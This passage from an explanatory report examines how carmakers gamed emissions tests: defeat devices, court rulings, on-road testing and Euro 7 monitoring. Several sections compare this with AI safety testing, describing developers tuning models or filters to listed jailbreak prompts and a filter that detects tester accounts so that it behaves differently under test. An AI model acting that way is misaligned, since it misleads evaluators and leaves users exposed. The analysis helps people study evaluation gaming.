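This assumption can affect the official value more than anything the laboratory measures. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams per kilometre with the engine running and nothing on battery power. A utility factor of 85%, which assumes that 85% of the distance is driven on battery power, gives it an official value of 24 grams. If its owner seldom plugs it in and drives only 10% of the distance on battery power, it emits 144. Rare charging explains only part of the gap between official and actual emissions, because the engine often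 runs even while the battery has charge.

The real figures are close to those in this example. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams on the road, against an official 24. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169. Díaz and colleagues put the gap between official and road emissions for plug-in hybrids at 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for 2023.

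The EU had planned to lower the utility factor on 29 November 2026 to match how people use plug-in hybrids. The day before, the Commission announced that it would postpone the change until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The Commission said this would give manufacturers time to invest in better vehicles, and the German car industry association welcomed it. EU governments or the European Parliament may still object. The regulator has data from hundreds of thousands of plug-in hybrids that contradict its assumption, but correcting the assumption would make the CO2 targets harder to meet.

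The law does provide for other uses of road data. The European Commission must assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust each manufacturer's CO2 results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official WLTP values, as the Commission explains in its report on the fuel meters.

### Who gains and who loses

The ICCT estimated in 2017 that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption cost the average household about €400 a year in extra fuel. This estimate compares a household's fuel bill with what it would have been if the official figure were accurate. It leaves out how much more the car might have cost if its maker had met the CO2 limit without tuning it to the test.

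*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) models two effects of gaming the test on car buyers. Exploiting the test costs a manufacturer less than meeting a CO2 limit honestly, which requires better technology or a different mix of cars, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers as lower prices. But buyers who believe the official figure may choose the wrong car. In simulations based on the European car market, the benefit from lower prices was much larger than the harm from mistaken choices over a wide range of assumptions. Buyers therefore gained on average, even when they believed the official figures.

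This result depends on a strict CO2 limit and on manufacturers passing their savings on to buyers. Without a limit, there would be no compliance costs to avoid, and misleading figures would only distort buyers' choices. Gaming the test still does harm when buyers gain, because the extra CO2 affects everyone, including people who never buy a car, and governments that tax cars by their official CO2 value lose revenue. Buyers and manufacturers who benefit from a weak test have little reason to demand an accurate one.

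Honest manufacturers also face pressure to game the test. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that a CO2 policy roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming the test when all its competitors are honest. A mandatory jailbreak test could have a similar effect on AI developers if tuning a model to the listed attacks were cheaper than making it more robust. A developer that didn't tune its model this way would spend more than competitors that did to get the same passing score.

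## Temperature windows and the legal line between tuning and cheating

The law let carmakers prepare a car well for the laboratory test, but it banned software that recognised the test, like Volkswagen's. Many European diesels fell between the two. Their software weakened NOx control in cold weather, at high engine loads or after a certain time, and the laboratory test largely missed these conditions. Regulators and courts have argued for years over which of these systems were illegal.

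### The American and European definitions

The EU's 2007 emissions regulation defines a defeat device as any "element of design" that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to adjust the emission controls, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The wording comes from US regulations. The European Parliament had proposed a phrase about conditions "typically arising" in normal use, but the drafters preferred the American wording, according to the judgment in a large English group claim, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026).

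Both sets of rules have three main exceptions. A device is lawful if:

- it is necessary to protect the engine (in the US, the vehicle) against damage or accident;
- it does nothing beyond what starting the engine requires; or
- the test substantially covers the conditions in which it operates.

The last exception does little harm, because a device that is active during the test also raises the measured emissions. The exception for engine protection has led to much more litigation, because almost any cut in exhaust recirculation reduces soot in the engine somewhat.

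In the United States, carmakers must also disclose such devices and justify them when they apply for certification. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1973 for failing to disclose two temperature-sensing switches. That year the EPA also ordered General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Toyota to stop using switches that turned off pollution controls in the cold. The companies denied that the switches were defeat devices and said the switches made engines more efficient. In 1998 the EPA announced fines of $83.4 million against seven makers of diesel truck engines, whose pollution controls worked throughout the 20-minute laboratory test but shut down during steady highway driving.

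### The timer in the Fiat 500X

Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X's control unit cleaned the car's NOx storage catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, well after the 20-minute European test ends. NOx emissions therefore rise on longer drives.

The timer gives a driver on the road the same 27 minutes of full NOx control as a technician in the laboratory, because it does not use speed, distance or steering to detect a test. This makes little difference under the EU definition of a defeat device, since the timer senses a parameter, the time since the engine started, and weakens NOx control on any drive longer than 27 minutes, which is normal use. The exceptions for engine starting and for conditions covered by the test do not apply, because the engine started long before and the test does not cover drives that long. That leaves only the exception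 for engine protection, and it is hard to see why an engine would need protection from catalyst cleaning in the 28th minute but not in the 20th.

The decision fell to Italy, whose authority had approved the car. Germany objected in 2016, but Italy considered the car lawful. The European Commission opened proceedings against Italy in 2017 for failing to act. Fiat denied using an illegal device.

### Temperature windows in the EU Court

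A temperature window is a range of outdoor temperatures in which the engine recirculates exhaust gas at the full rate. Outside that range the software lowers the rate, and NOx emissions rise. Engineers have a reason to lower the rate in the cold, when exhaust gas can condense and leave deposits in the recirculation system. But the old European test took place at 20 to 30 °C, so a carmaker could set the lower edge of the window at 15 °C without affecting the official result.

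In *CLCV*, decided in December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the exception in EU law for engine protection. A carmaker's software recognised the emissions test and reduced exhaust recirculation on the road. One question was whether this could be justified because it kept the engine from clogging and ageing. The Court held that clogging and ageing are ordinary wear, and that the exception covers only an immediate risk of sudden damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving.

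In July 2022 the Court applied this to a temperature window in *GSMB Invest*. The car was a Volkswagen that recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had introduced the window in the software update that was supposed to remove its original defeat device, and the German authority had approved it. The Court held that the window was itself a defeat device, because Europeans normally drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. Engine protection could justify it only if no other technical solution had been available when the car was approved. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

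In March 2023, the Court held in *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* that the ban protects individual buyers as well as the environment, and that a buyer who suffers damage because of an illegal device must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer. Each country decides the details. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set compensation at 5% to 15% of the purchase price. In August 2025, the EU Court added that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because an authority approved the car or the device.

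### The English trial

About 1.6 million car owners brought claims in England against 14 carmakers. The trial opened in October 2025 and examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged that these cars contained roughly 40 different defeat devices, none the same as Volkswagen's, and claimed that about seven of them recognised the test.

Under the owners' reading of the law, a device would be illegal even if it cut exhaust recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10 °C. Cockerill thought this reading would outlaw every or nearly every diesel of the period. Some of the carmakers argued that the law banned only true cheating, and others claimed such wide discretion that they could have done almost anything as long as the car passed the test. Carder, one of the researchers who had exposed Volkswagen and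 an expert witness for the owners, said he did not envy the court its task of drawing a line.

*CLCV* bound English courts because it came two weeks before the UK's Brexit transition period ended. Later EU rulings did not, so the judge, Cockerill, was free to draw her own line. She followed *CLCV* on what counts as damage but declined to follow *GSMB Invest* on temperature windows. She found that an Austrian court had misinformed the EU Court by telling it that diesel cars had to pass a cold test at −7 °C. That test sets limits on other pollutants for petrol cars, and even those limits are 15 to 18 times higher than the limits in warm conditions. The parties in *GSMB Invest* had also agreed that temperatures below 15 °C were normal, while the English parties disputed this.

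Under her own definition, a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make emission control work better in the test than outside it. Weaker control on the road is not enough. On this reading, a court need not decide which driving conditions are normal, so the regulation's words about normal use have little effect. In case a higher court disagrees, she gave a range for normal conditions of 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to about 600 metres. A window that starts at 15 °C would fail that standard too, unless an exception applied, so the EU Court's error about the cold test mattered less for Volkswagen's window than for the law in general. She also held, contrary to *GSMB Invest*, that the engine-protection exception can cover a device that operates for most of the year.

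The High Court delivered its judgment on 10 July 2026 and rejected most of the main allegations, according to its press summary, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). Two devices failed. One was a coolant control in some Mercedes cars, which the owners said kept the engine artificially cool during the test so that the software would not reduce exhaust recirculation as the engine warmed up. The other was a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. These two and a Renault device that cut recirculation at high engine torque show how much depends on the definition:

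| Device | Aimed at the test | Weaker NOx control proved | Defeat device under the English definition | Under a definition based on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes coolant control | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peugeot-Citroën split injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renault torque cut-off | No | Yes | No | Yes |

When testers disabled the Mercedes device, NOx emissions in the laboratory test did not materially change. The English definition therefore covers a device with no proven effect on pollution but excludes one that made NOx control worse on the road. That result is sensible for a law meant to punish deception but poor for one meant to reduce pollution. Purpose is also hard to prove. The experts' reports in this trial ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Mercedes called no witness from the company to explain its choices.

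The ruling also applies to roughly 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The owners did win on compensation in principle, as Cockerill agreed with the EU Court that buyers can sue over an illegal device. The court scheduled a further trial on remedies for October 2026. Martyn Day, a lawyer for the owners, said in Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* that the UK was now the only significant place in Europe where carmakers were free to sell cars with such devices.

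On 8 October the judge refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). So they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports that their lawyers intend to do so.

### Software doping

Computer scientists have tried to define this kind of cheating without relying on anyone's intention. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) informally calls software "doped" if its maker has hidden a function in it that deliberately serves someone else at the expense of the user or society. The paper's formal definition leaves out intention because it is so hard to establish. The paper illustrates this difficulty with an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs. This looked deliberate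 but turned out to be a fault, which Apple later fixed.

The formal definition compares a system with itself. Take a standard input *i*, such as the official test cycle, and a slightly different input *i′*. Let S(*i*) be the system's output, such as NOx per kilometre. For a system that always gives the same output for the same input, the system is "robustly clean" if:

if d_in(*i*, *i′*) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(S(*i*), S(*i′*)) ≤ κ_out

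Here d_in measures the distance between inputs and d_out the distance between outputs. The tolerance κ_in sets what counts as a small departure from the test, and κ_out sets how much the output may change in response. A regulator could fix both tolerances, or a manufacturer could publish them as a promise to buyers.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this with a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia on a dynamometer. They allowed the speed to differ from the European cycle by up to 15 km/h and the NOx emissions to change by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre. The car emitted 180 milligrams per kilometre on the European cycle, so it could emit up to 360 on a variant and still pass.

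In one variant, the driver accelerated harder in parts of the cycle, and the car emitted 204 milligrams, which is 24 above 180 and well within the tolerance. In another, the planned speed wavered by up to 5 km/h above and below the schedule, and the car emitted 584 milligrams. That is 404 above 180, so the car failed. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since Cockerill records expert evidence that repeated runs on the same dynamometer typically vary by about 10% either way. The car's CO2 emissions were slightly lower than on the ordinary cycle, so it didn't burn more fuel. The cause could still be either a defeat device or just a control system that works poorly when speed wavers.

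This experiment measured input distance by speed alone. A run at 10 °C that followed the same speed schedule would therefore have a distance of zero, and a temperature window that added more than 180 milligrams would fail. A carmaker could object that 10 °C is too far from laboratory conditions to count as a small departure. The dispute over normal driving conditions, which took up days of the English trial, would then become one over how to measure distance and where to set κ_in.

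The Fiat timer would pass if the standard input were a single 20-minute cycle, because that cycle provides nothing to compare with the 28th minute. Two consecutive cycles last 39 minutes and would expose it. The joint tests for the English trial included four consecutive cycles, although the later ones are harder to compare with the first because the engine is already warm.

Another weakness of a fixed tolerance is that it permits the same change in emissions for a tiny departure from the test as for a large one, and sets no limit once the departure exceeds κ_in. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also offer a version in which the permitted change depends on the size of the departure. If a contract allowed 12 milligrams for each km/h of departure, a departure of 5 km/h would allow 60 milligrams and one of 15 km/h would allow 180. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Biewer,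 Baum and colleagues develop this version further and use it to check whether automated decisions treat similar people similarly.

Neither version sets an absolute standard. A car that emits 600 milligrams everywhere counts as clean under both, because it emits the same amount in the test. The Nissan emitted 180 milligrams on the ordinary cycle, more than twice the Euro 6 limit of 80, which the researchers attributed to missing calibration and the lack of the manufacturer's own preparations for the test. Neither version makes an exception for engine protection, although D'Argenio and colleagues limit the definition to small departures partly because safety may require different behaviour under larger ones. Passing any number of tests can't prove that a system is clean, because the next variant might fail.

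### Ferrara's three conditions

For an AI system to count as having a defeat device, Ferrara requires three things:

1. A detector: some property of the input, π, is more or less common in tests than in use.
2. A concealed switch: the model behaves differently when π is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. A favourable gap: the model's average score on the test's stated criterion is higher in tests than in use by at least some positive amount Δ.

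Ferrara uses the legal term without requiring intent, and chose it partly for its association with strict liability, under which a company is liable for a violation whether or not it meant to commit one. The English ruling, issued two months after the paper, did require a purpose.

The definition deliberately excludes two cases. A safety filter that openly refuses suspicious prompts isn't a defeat device, because it conceals nothing. A model that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs isn't one either, because in Ferrara's view no property of the input triggers the drop in performance.

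The formal conditions do not exclude ordinary weakness. Suppose a model passes 99% of test prompts and 60% of prompts in use, and let π be the property "the model passes this prompt". π meets the first condition because it is more common in tests than in use. It also meets the second, apart from concealment, because the model behaves differently on prompts it passes and prompts it fails. So whenever the same model does better on a pass-or-fail test than in use, passing can itself serve as the property that detects the test. To exclude ordinary weakness, the definition would have to restrict π to properties that reveal a test, or that the model demonstrably uses to recognise one.

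### A filter that knows the wording

A filter could refuse known jailbreak wording but let the same request through when someone rewords it. For example, it might stop 990 of 1,000 listed prompts, just enough to pass the hypothetical 99% rule, but only 600 after testers reword every prompt without changing what it asks for.

To apply the software-doping definition, let the distance between two prompts be zero if they ask for the same thing, and let the output be 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmful answer. With any κ_out below 1, the system is doped if it refuses even one listed prompt but gives a harmful answer when that prompt is reworded. At least 390 of the 1,000 pairs fit this pattern. But the verdict would be the same for a developer who had worked hard to block rewordings and missed a few. A model with no safeguards would count as clean, because it answers every version. Distance is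 also harder to measure for language than for speed, since changing one word can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one that the model should answer.

Under Ferrara's definition, the listed wording is the detector, and the gap is 39 percentage points if the reworded prompts represent real attacks. Whether the filter is a defeat device then depends on concealment. It is not one if the developer says openly that it only matches known wording, but it may be one if the developer presents it as general protection. The filter's code and its effect on users could be identical in both cases, so the concealment condition measures the developer's candour more than the filter's strength.

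The filter is not cheating in itself, because familiar jailbreak wording is good evidence of an attack and a developer would want to block it even if no test existed. Matching a test cycle, by contrast, gives an engine no reason to pollute less. The filter also stops real attackers who use the listed wording, but that alone would not clear it, since Volkswagen's software would also have kept the exhaust clean for a driver who happened to follow the test cycle on the road. A temperature window is a less clear case, because cold weather gives engineers a real reason to adjust the engine, but not necessarily at 15 °C.

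The filter's failure on new wording is a result of tuning if the developer concentrated on the listed prompts because the rule counted them, and an ordinary weakness if the developer trained the filter on every attack it knew of but the protection didn't carry over. Test scores alone can't separate the two, so a regulator would need the developer's records. It would be cheating if the filter also looked for signs of the tester, such as the account sending the prompts, and refused the listed wording only when it found them.

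## Europe's on-road emissions test

Since September 2017, a new car model has had to pass a test on public roads, as well as one in the laboratory, before its maker can sell it in the EU. In the road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), a driver takes the car through ordinary traffic with instruments attached. There is no speed schedule, and the car's speed depends partly on traffic lights, junctions and other vehicles. Software cannot use stored curves like Volkswagen's to recognize this test, because the trip's curve is not known in advance.

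National experts approved the first version of the test in May 2015, four months before the EPA's notice to Volkswagen. According to DieselNet's guide *EU*, a main reason for the test was the gap between diesel cars' NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The first version only required manufacturers to measure and report emissions. The second version, which the experts approved in October 2015, set a binding limit.

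### The trip

The car carries a portable emissions measurement system, the kind of equipment that exposed Volkswagen. The newest systems weigh about 30 kilograms. Analysers measure the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, a flow meter measures how much exhaust leaves the pipe, and a satellite receiver tracks the car's position.

The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and has an urban, a rural and a motorway part, each more than 16 kilometres long. The rules count driving at up to 60 km/h as urban, 60 to 90 km/h as rural and anything faster as motorway. Urban driving must make up 29% to 44% of the distance.

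The temperature and altitude must also fall within set ranges. *Real Driving Emissions*, a page by the catalyst makers' association AECC, describes "moderate" conditions as 0 to 30 °C and up to 700 metres above sea level. "Extended" conditions widen these limits to −7 to 35 °C and up to 1,300 metres. The newest rules raise the upper temperature limit to 38 °C. The test is more lenient in extended conditions, because the tester divides the measured emissions by 1.6. A car that emits 128 milligrams of NOx per kilometre at −5 °C therefore counts as emitting 80.

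One further limit uses speed multiplied by acceleration to exclude very aggressive driving, and another uses a measure of average acceleration to exclude very gentle driving. The rules also cap the total climb. A trip that breaks any of these limits is invalid, and the tester has to drive another.

### From raw data to a pass or fail

For each second of the trip, the software multiplies the concentration of NOx by the exhaust flow to get a mass. It adds up these masses and divides the total by the distance. A car that emits 6.3 grams over 90 kilometres has a raw result of 70 milligrams per kilometre.

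The software then checks whether the trip was unusually hard or easy. It divides the data into overlapping stretches and compares the CO2 emissions in each with the car's laboratory results. The trip is invalid if too many stretches are far from those results.

A valid result may still need a correction:

M = m × RF

Here m is the raw result, M is the final result, and RF is a factor based on the ratio of the car's CO2 emissions per kilometre on the road to those in the laboratory. RF is 1 for most trips. It falls below 1 if the car's CO2 emissions are more than 20% to 30% above the laboratory value, because burning that much extra fuel suggests the trip was demanding.

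This correction makes the road result depend partly on the laboratory test. Suppose two cars both emit 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the same trip. If the first car has a laboratory value of 125, its road emissions are 20% higher than that value. If the second has a laboratory value of 110, perhaps because its maker tuned it better for the laboratory, its road emissions are 36% higher, and the correction may lower its NOx result.

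A car's final result has to meet the limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part alone. Otherwise low emissions on the motorway could offset high emissions in the city. A car that emits 150 milligrams per kilometre over 33 urban kilometres and 40 over the other 67 averages 76 over the whole trip, but it fails on the urban part.

Earlier versions of the test were weaker. At first the rules excluded emissions from a cold start, before the catalysts have warmed up. Testers could also choose between two statistical methods for evaluating the data, one from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and one from the Technical University of Graz. The third version, published in 2017, added cold starts, and the fourth, published in 2018, replaced both methods with the simpler calculation above.

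### The conformity factor

A car may emit more NOx on the road than in the laboratory and still pass. The conformity factor sets how much more:

on-road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

For diesel cars under the Euro 6 standard, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The on-road limit has come down in steps:

| Stage | Conformity factor | On-road NOx limit for diesels (mg/km) |
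|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d, as first planned | 1.5 | 120 |
| Euro 6d, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114.4 |
| Euro 6e, adopted in August 2022 | 1.10 | 88 |

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), which introduced the factor, gave two reasons for setting it above 1. Measurements are less certain on the road than in the laboratory, and manufacturers needed time to adapt. The factor of 2.1 allowed for both, while the planned 1.5 allowed only for measurement error, which the European Commission put at up to 50%.

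An allowance for adaptation should end on a fixed date, whereas an allowance for measurement error should shrink as instruments improve. After a legal challenge to the factors, the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to a new proposal described them as a way to gradually narrow the gap between laboratory and road emissions. EU Monitor's note on the same proposal instead mentions technical and statistical uncertainty.

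Some allowance for measurement error is reasonable. If the instruments read 10% too high, a car that emits 80 milligrams, which is within the limit, shows 88 and would fail without a margin. But instruments can also read too low. If they read 10% low, a car that emits 97 milligrams would pass with a limit of 88. The margin protects manufacturers from false failures, but it also lets more cars pass that are over the limit.

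The first margins were also larger than the instruments required. DieselNet reports that the JRC estimated the necessary margin at 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021, when the legal margin was 43%. In September 2020 the European Parliament (2020) voted to end the factor by 30 September 2022 and judge cars on the measurements alone. The Council, which represents national governments, replied that the instruments were still inaccurate and that ending the factor without scientific evidence would be wrong. Parliament and the Council had not agreed by April 2021.

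### Three cities against the Commission

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. They wanted to restrict polluting cars in their streets but believed EU law barred them from excluding any car that had passed the official tests, so a more lenient test would force them to admit dirtier cars. Courthouse News reported that the Commission had given in to industry pressure when it set the factors.

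In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for the cities, according to its *Press Release No 198/18* (2018). The European Parliament and the Council had set the limit of 80 milligrams and required cars to meet it in real driving. The Commission could decide how to test cars, but it could not change an essential part of the law. By multiplying the limit by 2.1 or 1.5, it had in effect set a new one. The court accepted that technical problems might justify some adjustment. But with a difference this large, nobody could tell from the test whether a car met the Euro 6 standard.

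The judges annulled the limits but left the rest of the test in place. To avoid a legal gap, they kept the limits in force for at least a year while legislators changed the law. They rejected Paris's claim for one euro for damage to its image. In June 2019 the Commission asked the Parliament and the Council to write the factors into the law themselves.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. An adviser to the Court of Justice sided with the cities in 2021, but the court overturned the ruling in January 2022. It held that the cities had no right to bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022). The type-approval law stops countries from keeping approved cars off the market but still lets a city limit where people drive them.

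The cities lost the case but learned that they could restrict even cars that had passed the test. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission was entitled to set the factors. Seven months later, the Commission cut the factor to 1.10.

### NOx before and after

Even a conformity factor of 2.1 would have allowed Euro 5 diesels only 378 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, far less than the average of 620 that the JRC reported in 2011.

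The ICCT (2014) combined measurements from portable instruments on recent diesel cars from the EU and the United States, and found strong evidence that cars in both markets still exceeded the NOx limits on the road. It also used the detailed data to link high NOx readings to the driving conditions that caused them. The cars emitted little carbon monoxide and few unburned hydrocarbons, so the problem lay mainly in NOx control.

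To be approved since September 2017, a diesel model has had to emit no more than 168 milligrams on a valid moderate-condition trip. Under Euro 6e the limit is 88. These limits are 73% and 86% below the earlier average of 620, but actual emissions could have fallen by more or less than that, because 620 is an average of measurements and the newer figures are legal maximums for a test. DieselNet credits the on-road test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls and with the spread of particulate filters on petrol cars. It says far more diesels now comply under most operating conditions.

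Publicity, lawsuits and the threat of city bans also put pressure on carmakers in these years, so the test probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement. But it changed what they had to do to sell a car. Software that weakened NOx control in ordinary traffic had once helped them save fuel and parts, but now it could prevent a car from being approved.

### Tuning to the permitted range

Carmakers can't know the exact trip in advance, but they know its limits. An engine could run cleanly between −7 and 38 °C and much less cleanly at −8 °C. It could also weaken its NOx controls above 1,300 metres or when the driver accelerates harder than the rules allow, and none of this would affect a valid test result.

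Conditions outside the test's permitted range can matter even if they are rare. Suppose a car emits 60 milligrams of NOx per kilometre inside that range and 600 outside it, and its owner drives 5% of the distance outside it. The car averages 87 milligrams per kilometre, and that 5% of the distance accounts for about a third of its NOx.

Critics and industry disagree about how much driving a fair test should cover, as their choice of routes shows. The ICCT (2017) had a laboratory drive four Euro 6 cars on a route that met the official rules and on another with abrupt driving at high altitude. It also had them tested in colder air than the regulations required. Transport & Environment used two permitted routes and one aggressive, high-altitude route for three cars approved under the on-road test. By contrast, a study by the engineering consultancy Ricardo (2018), published by the oil refiners'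 research body Concawe, used only test data from moderate conditions. It described these conditions as designed to cover most driving in Europe.

*On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) reports on 21 cars driven inside and outside the official range of test conditions. According to the study, the test covers a large share of real driving, but its limits on altitude, temperature and driving style leave some situations out.

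Manufacturers can fairly argue that no engine works equally well everywhere and that they must know what to design for, much as the *Chrysler* court held. Critics can reply that people also breathe the exhaust from cars on mountain roads. The Commission foresaw that carmakers might argue for limits that suited their engines. A recital of its 2016 regulation, on the legal database EUR-Lex, allows only "objective scientific reasons" for judging how severe a trip is and excludes reasons based only on how a manufacturer has calibrated the engine.

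The permitted temperature range is much wider than in the old laboratory test. A temperature window that starts at 15 °C, like Volkswagen's, now falls well inside the permitted range, so a test at 5 °C could expose it. The permitted range is also wider than the 3 to 30 °C that Cockerill would have treated as normal in the English trial.

A road test measures a car's emissions at 5 °C only if somebody drives it at that temperature. Manufacturers perform the approval tests themselves and can choose a mild day and a favourable route. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) acknowledged that a single test at approval cannot cover the full range of traffic and weather, and called later checks on cars in use "of utmost importance".

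A jailbreak test could work the same way, with a regulator writing new prompts for each test within published categories of attack instead of using a fixed list. Developers could no longer memorise the prompts, but they could still concentrate on the published categories and neglect the rest. They would have a further advantage if they could choose which prompts to run, as carmakers choose the day and the route.

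### Checks on cars already sold

Under the old system, the authority that had approved a car was also mainly responsible for policing it. That authority had little reason to look for its own mistakes, and carmakers could take their business to another country's authority. The EU reformed this system in 2018 with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020.

The reform requires every country to test cars already on the market. Each country must do at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and a fifth of these tests must concern emissions. A country with 2.8 million registrations therefore has to do at least 70 tests, 14 of them on emissions. That is few compared with the number of models on sale, so it matters a lot which cars are tested.

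The Commission now tests cars too, and so can independent laboratories and other organisations that the authorities recognise. Manufacturers must give them the data they need. The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. For 100,000 such cars, the maximum would be €3 billion.

Separate checks, called in-service conformity, test whether cars stay clean as they age. The regulation that updated these checks (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) aimed to limit on-road emissions throughout a car's normal life. For models approved since January 2019, the checks include the on-road test and apply until the car is five years old or has covered 100,000 kilometres. Testers use customers' cars, which also makes it harder to submit a specially prepared prototype.

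Manufacturers can also declare a maximum, lower than the legal limit, for emissions on any on-road trip. If tests show that the cars exceed this maximum plus the margin for error, the manufacturer must correct the problem even if the cars are within the legal limit.

The authority that approved a car model still decides whether the model has failed and approves the plan to fix it. Outside testers report any failures they find to that authority. Another country's authority can object, and if the two cannot agree, a formal EU procedure begins. Germany and Italy disagreed over the Fiat 500X, and the Italian approval stayed in place.

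### What Euro 7 changed in November 2026

The Euro 7 standard took effect for new types of cars and vans on 29 November 2026. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported that day that Euro 7 focuses on brakes, tyres and batteries and leaves the rules on exhaust carbon emissions unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) also keeps the NOx limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre. The on-road test now follows a United Nations regulation and keeps Euro 6e's 10% margin for error.

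Much of the standard applies later:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2026 | Euro 7 rules for new types of cars and vans |
| 29 November 2027 | The same rules for all new cars and vans |
| By the end of 2027 | Manufacturers' first delivery of data from on-board emissions monitors |
| 1 July 2028 | Wear limits for new types of car tyres |
| 1 July 2030 | Euro 7 rules for cars and vans from small manufacturers |

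A dealer can therefore still sell a new Euro 6 car if its type already has approval. Some Euro 6e models can also qualify as Euro 7 without new tests if the manufacturer declares that they meet the new rules and the technical service agrees that the old results are good enough.

Euro 7 doubles the period in which a car must meet emissions limits, to ten years or 200,000 kilometres. The ordinary limits apply for the first eight years or 160,000 kilometres. After that, the car may emit 20% more, which for a diesel means up to 96 milligrams of NOx per kilometre.

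### Monitors on every trip

New Euro 7 types must monitor their own NOx emissions. After each trip, the car estimates its average emissions in milligrams per kilometre, including the cold start and any driving outside the on-road test's range. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025) lets the car use sensors, a computer model of the engine or both, as long as the estimate gives a "reasonable indication" of actual emissions. The car also records how far it drove without using a sensor.

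The monitor has a "normal", an "intermediate" and an "error" status. It should switch to "error" if the car would emit at least 2.5 times the limit in an official test, which for a diesel is 200 milligrams of NOx. The driver then gets a warning. If nobody repairs the car within a set period, the car automatically restricts its own use. This threshold will catch broken or tampered cars, but not a model that always emits 190 milligrams, more than twice the limit.

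The trip records can help with such a model. Cars send a random sample of them to the manufacturer, which must pass them on to the authorities without details that identify the owner. The car chooses the sample by running each trip's data through a fixed formula that produces a seemingly random string, which makes it harder to send only the cleanest trips. If one model's records show high NOx on cold days, an authority can test a few of those cars in the cold.

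The weakness is that the manufacturer designs the monitor and runs the servers that collect the data. A biased engine model could produce a reading of 70 milligrams when the car emits 150. Authorities therefore have to check the monitors as well as the exhaust.

Another provision could help a manufacturer avoid failures. Cars with an "error" status don't qualify for in-service emissions tests, and a completed test becomes void if the status changes to "error" afterwards. This is meant to keep faulty cars from counting against a sound design, but a manufacturer could benefit from a monitor that reports errors too readily. The warnings and restrictions its customers would face make this less tempting.

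### The ban on manipulation devices

Euro 7 also replaces the term "defeat device" with "manipulation device", meaning any design element that makes a car appear to comply in a test when it doesn't comply on the road. The term also covers anything that falsifies sensor data or data on fuel use, electric range or battery wear. The new definition doesn't require the device to sense temperature, speed or any other parameter, and doesn't mention the maker's purpose. According to a recital, authorities should interpret the ban broadly, in line with the EU Court's rulings on defeat devices.

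The definition of a manipulation device still depends on what the rules require. A car that pollutes heavily only at −10 °C, outside the range of the on-road test, could arguably still comply and so contain no such device. Diesels are also exempt from Euro 7's cold laboratory test. Their makers must instead explain to the authority how exhaust recirculation works at low temperatures and how it affects emissions.

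The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) requires manufacturers to document why their cars contain no manipulation device. The documentation must cover the strategies that change how emission control works in particular conditions. An undisclosed change is then grounds for suspicion, and the authority does not have to prove what the engineers intended.

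Once the cars are on sale, authorities look for undocumented changes in emissions that occur when a car detects a test. The regulation advises them to vary their tests, since a car could be designed to detect any single one. They judge the results against special thresholds instead of the ordinary limits. A suspicious change in a car's behaviour can therefore count against it, even though a result above 80 milligrams on an unusual test need not.

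## Unpredictable inspection of polluters

American regulators learned from truck engines, long before Euro 7, that one fixed test was not enough.

### Truck engines on the highway

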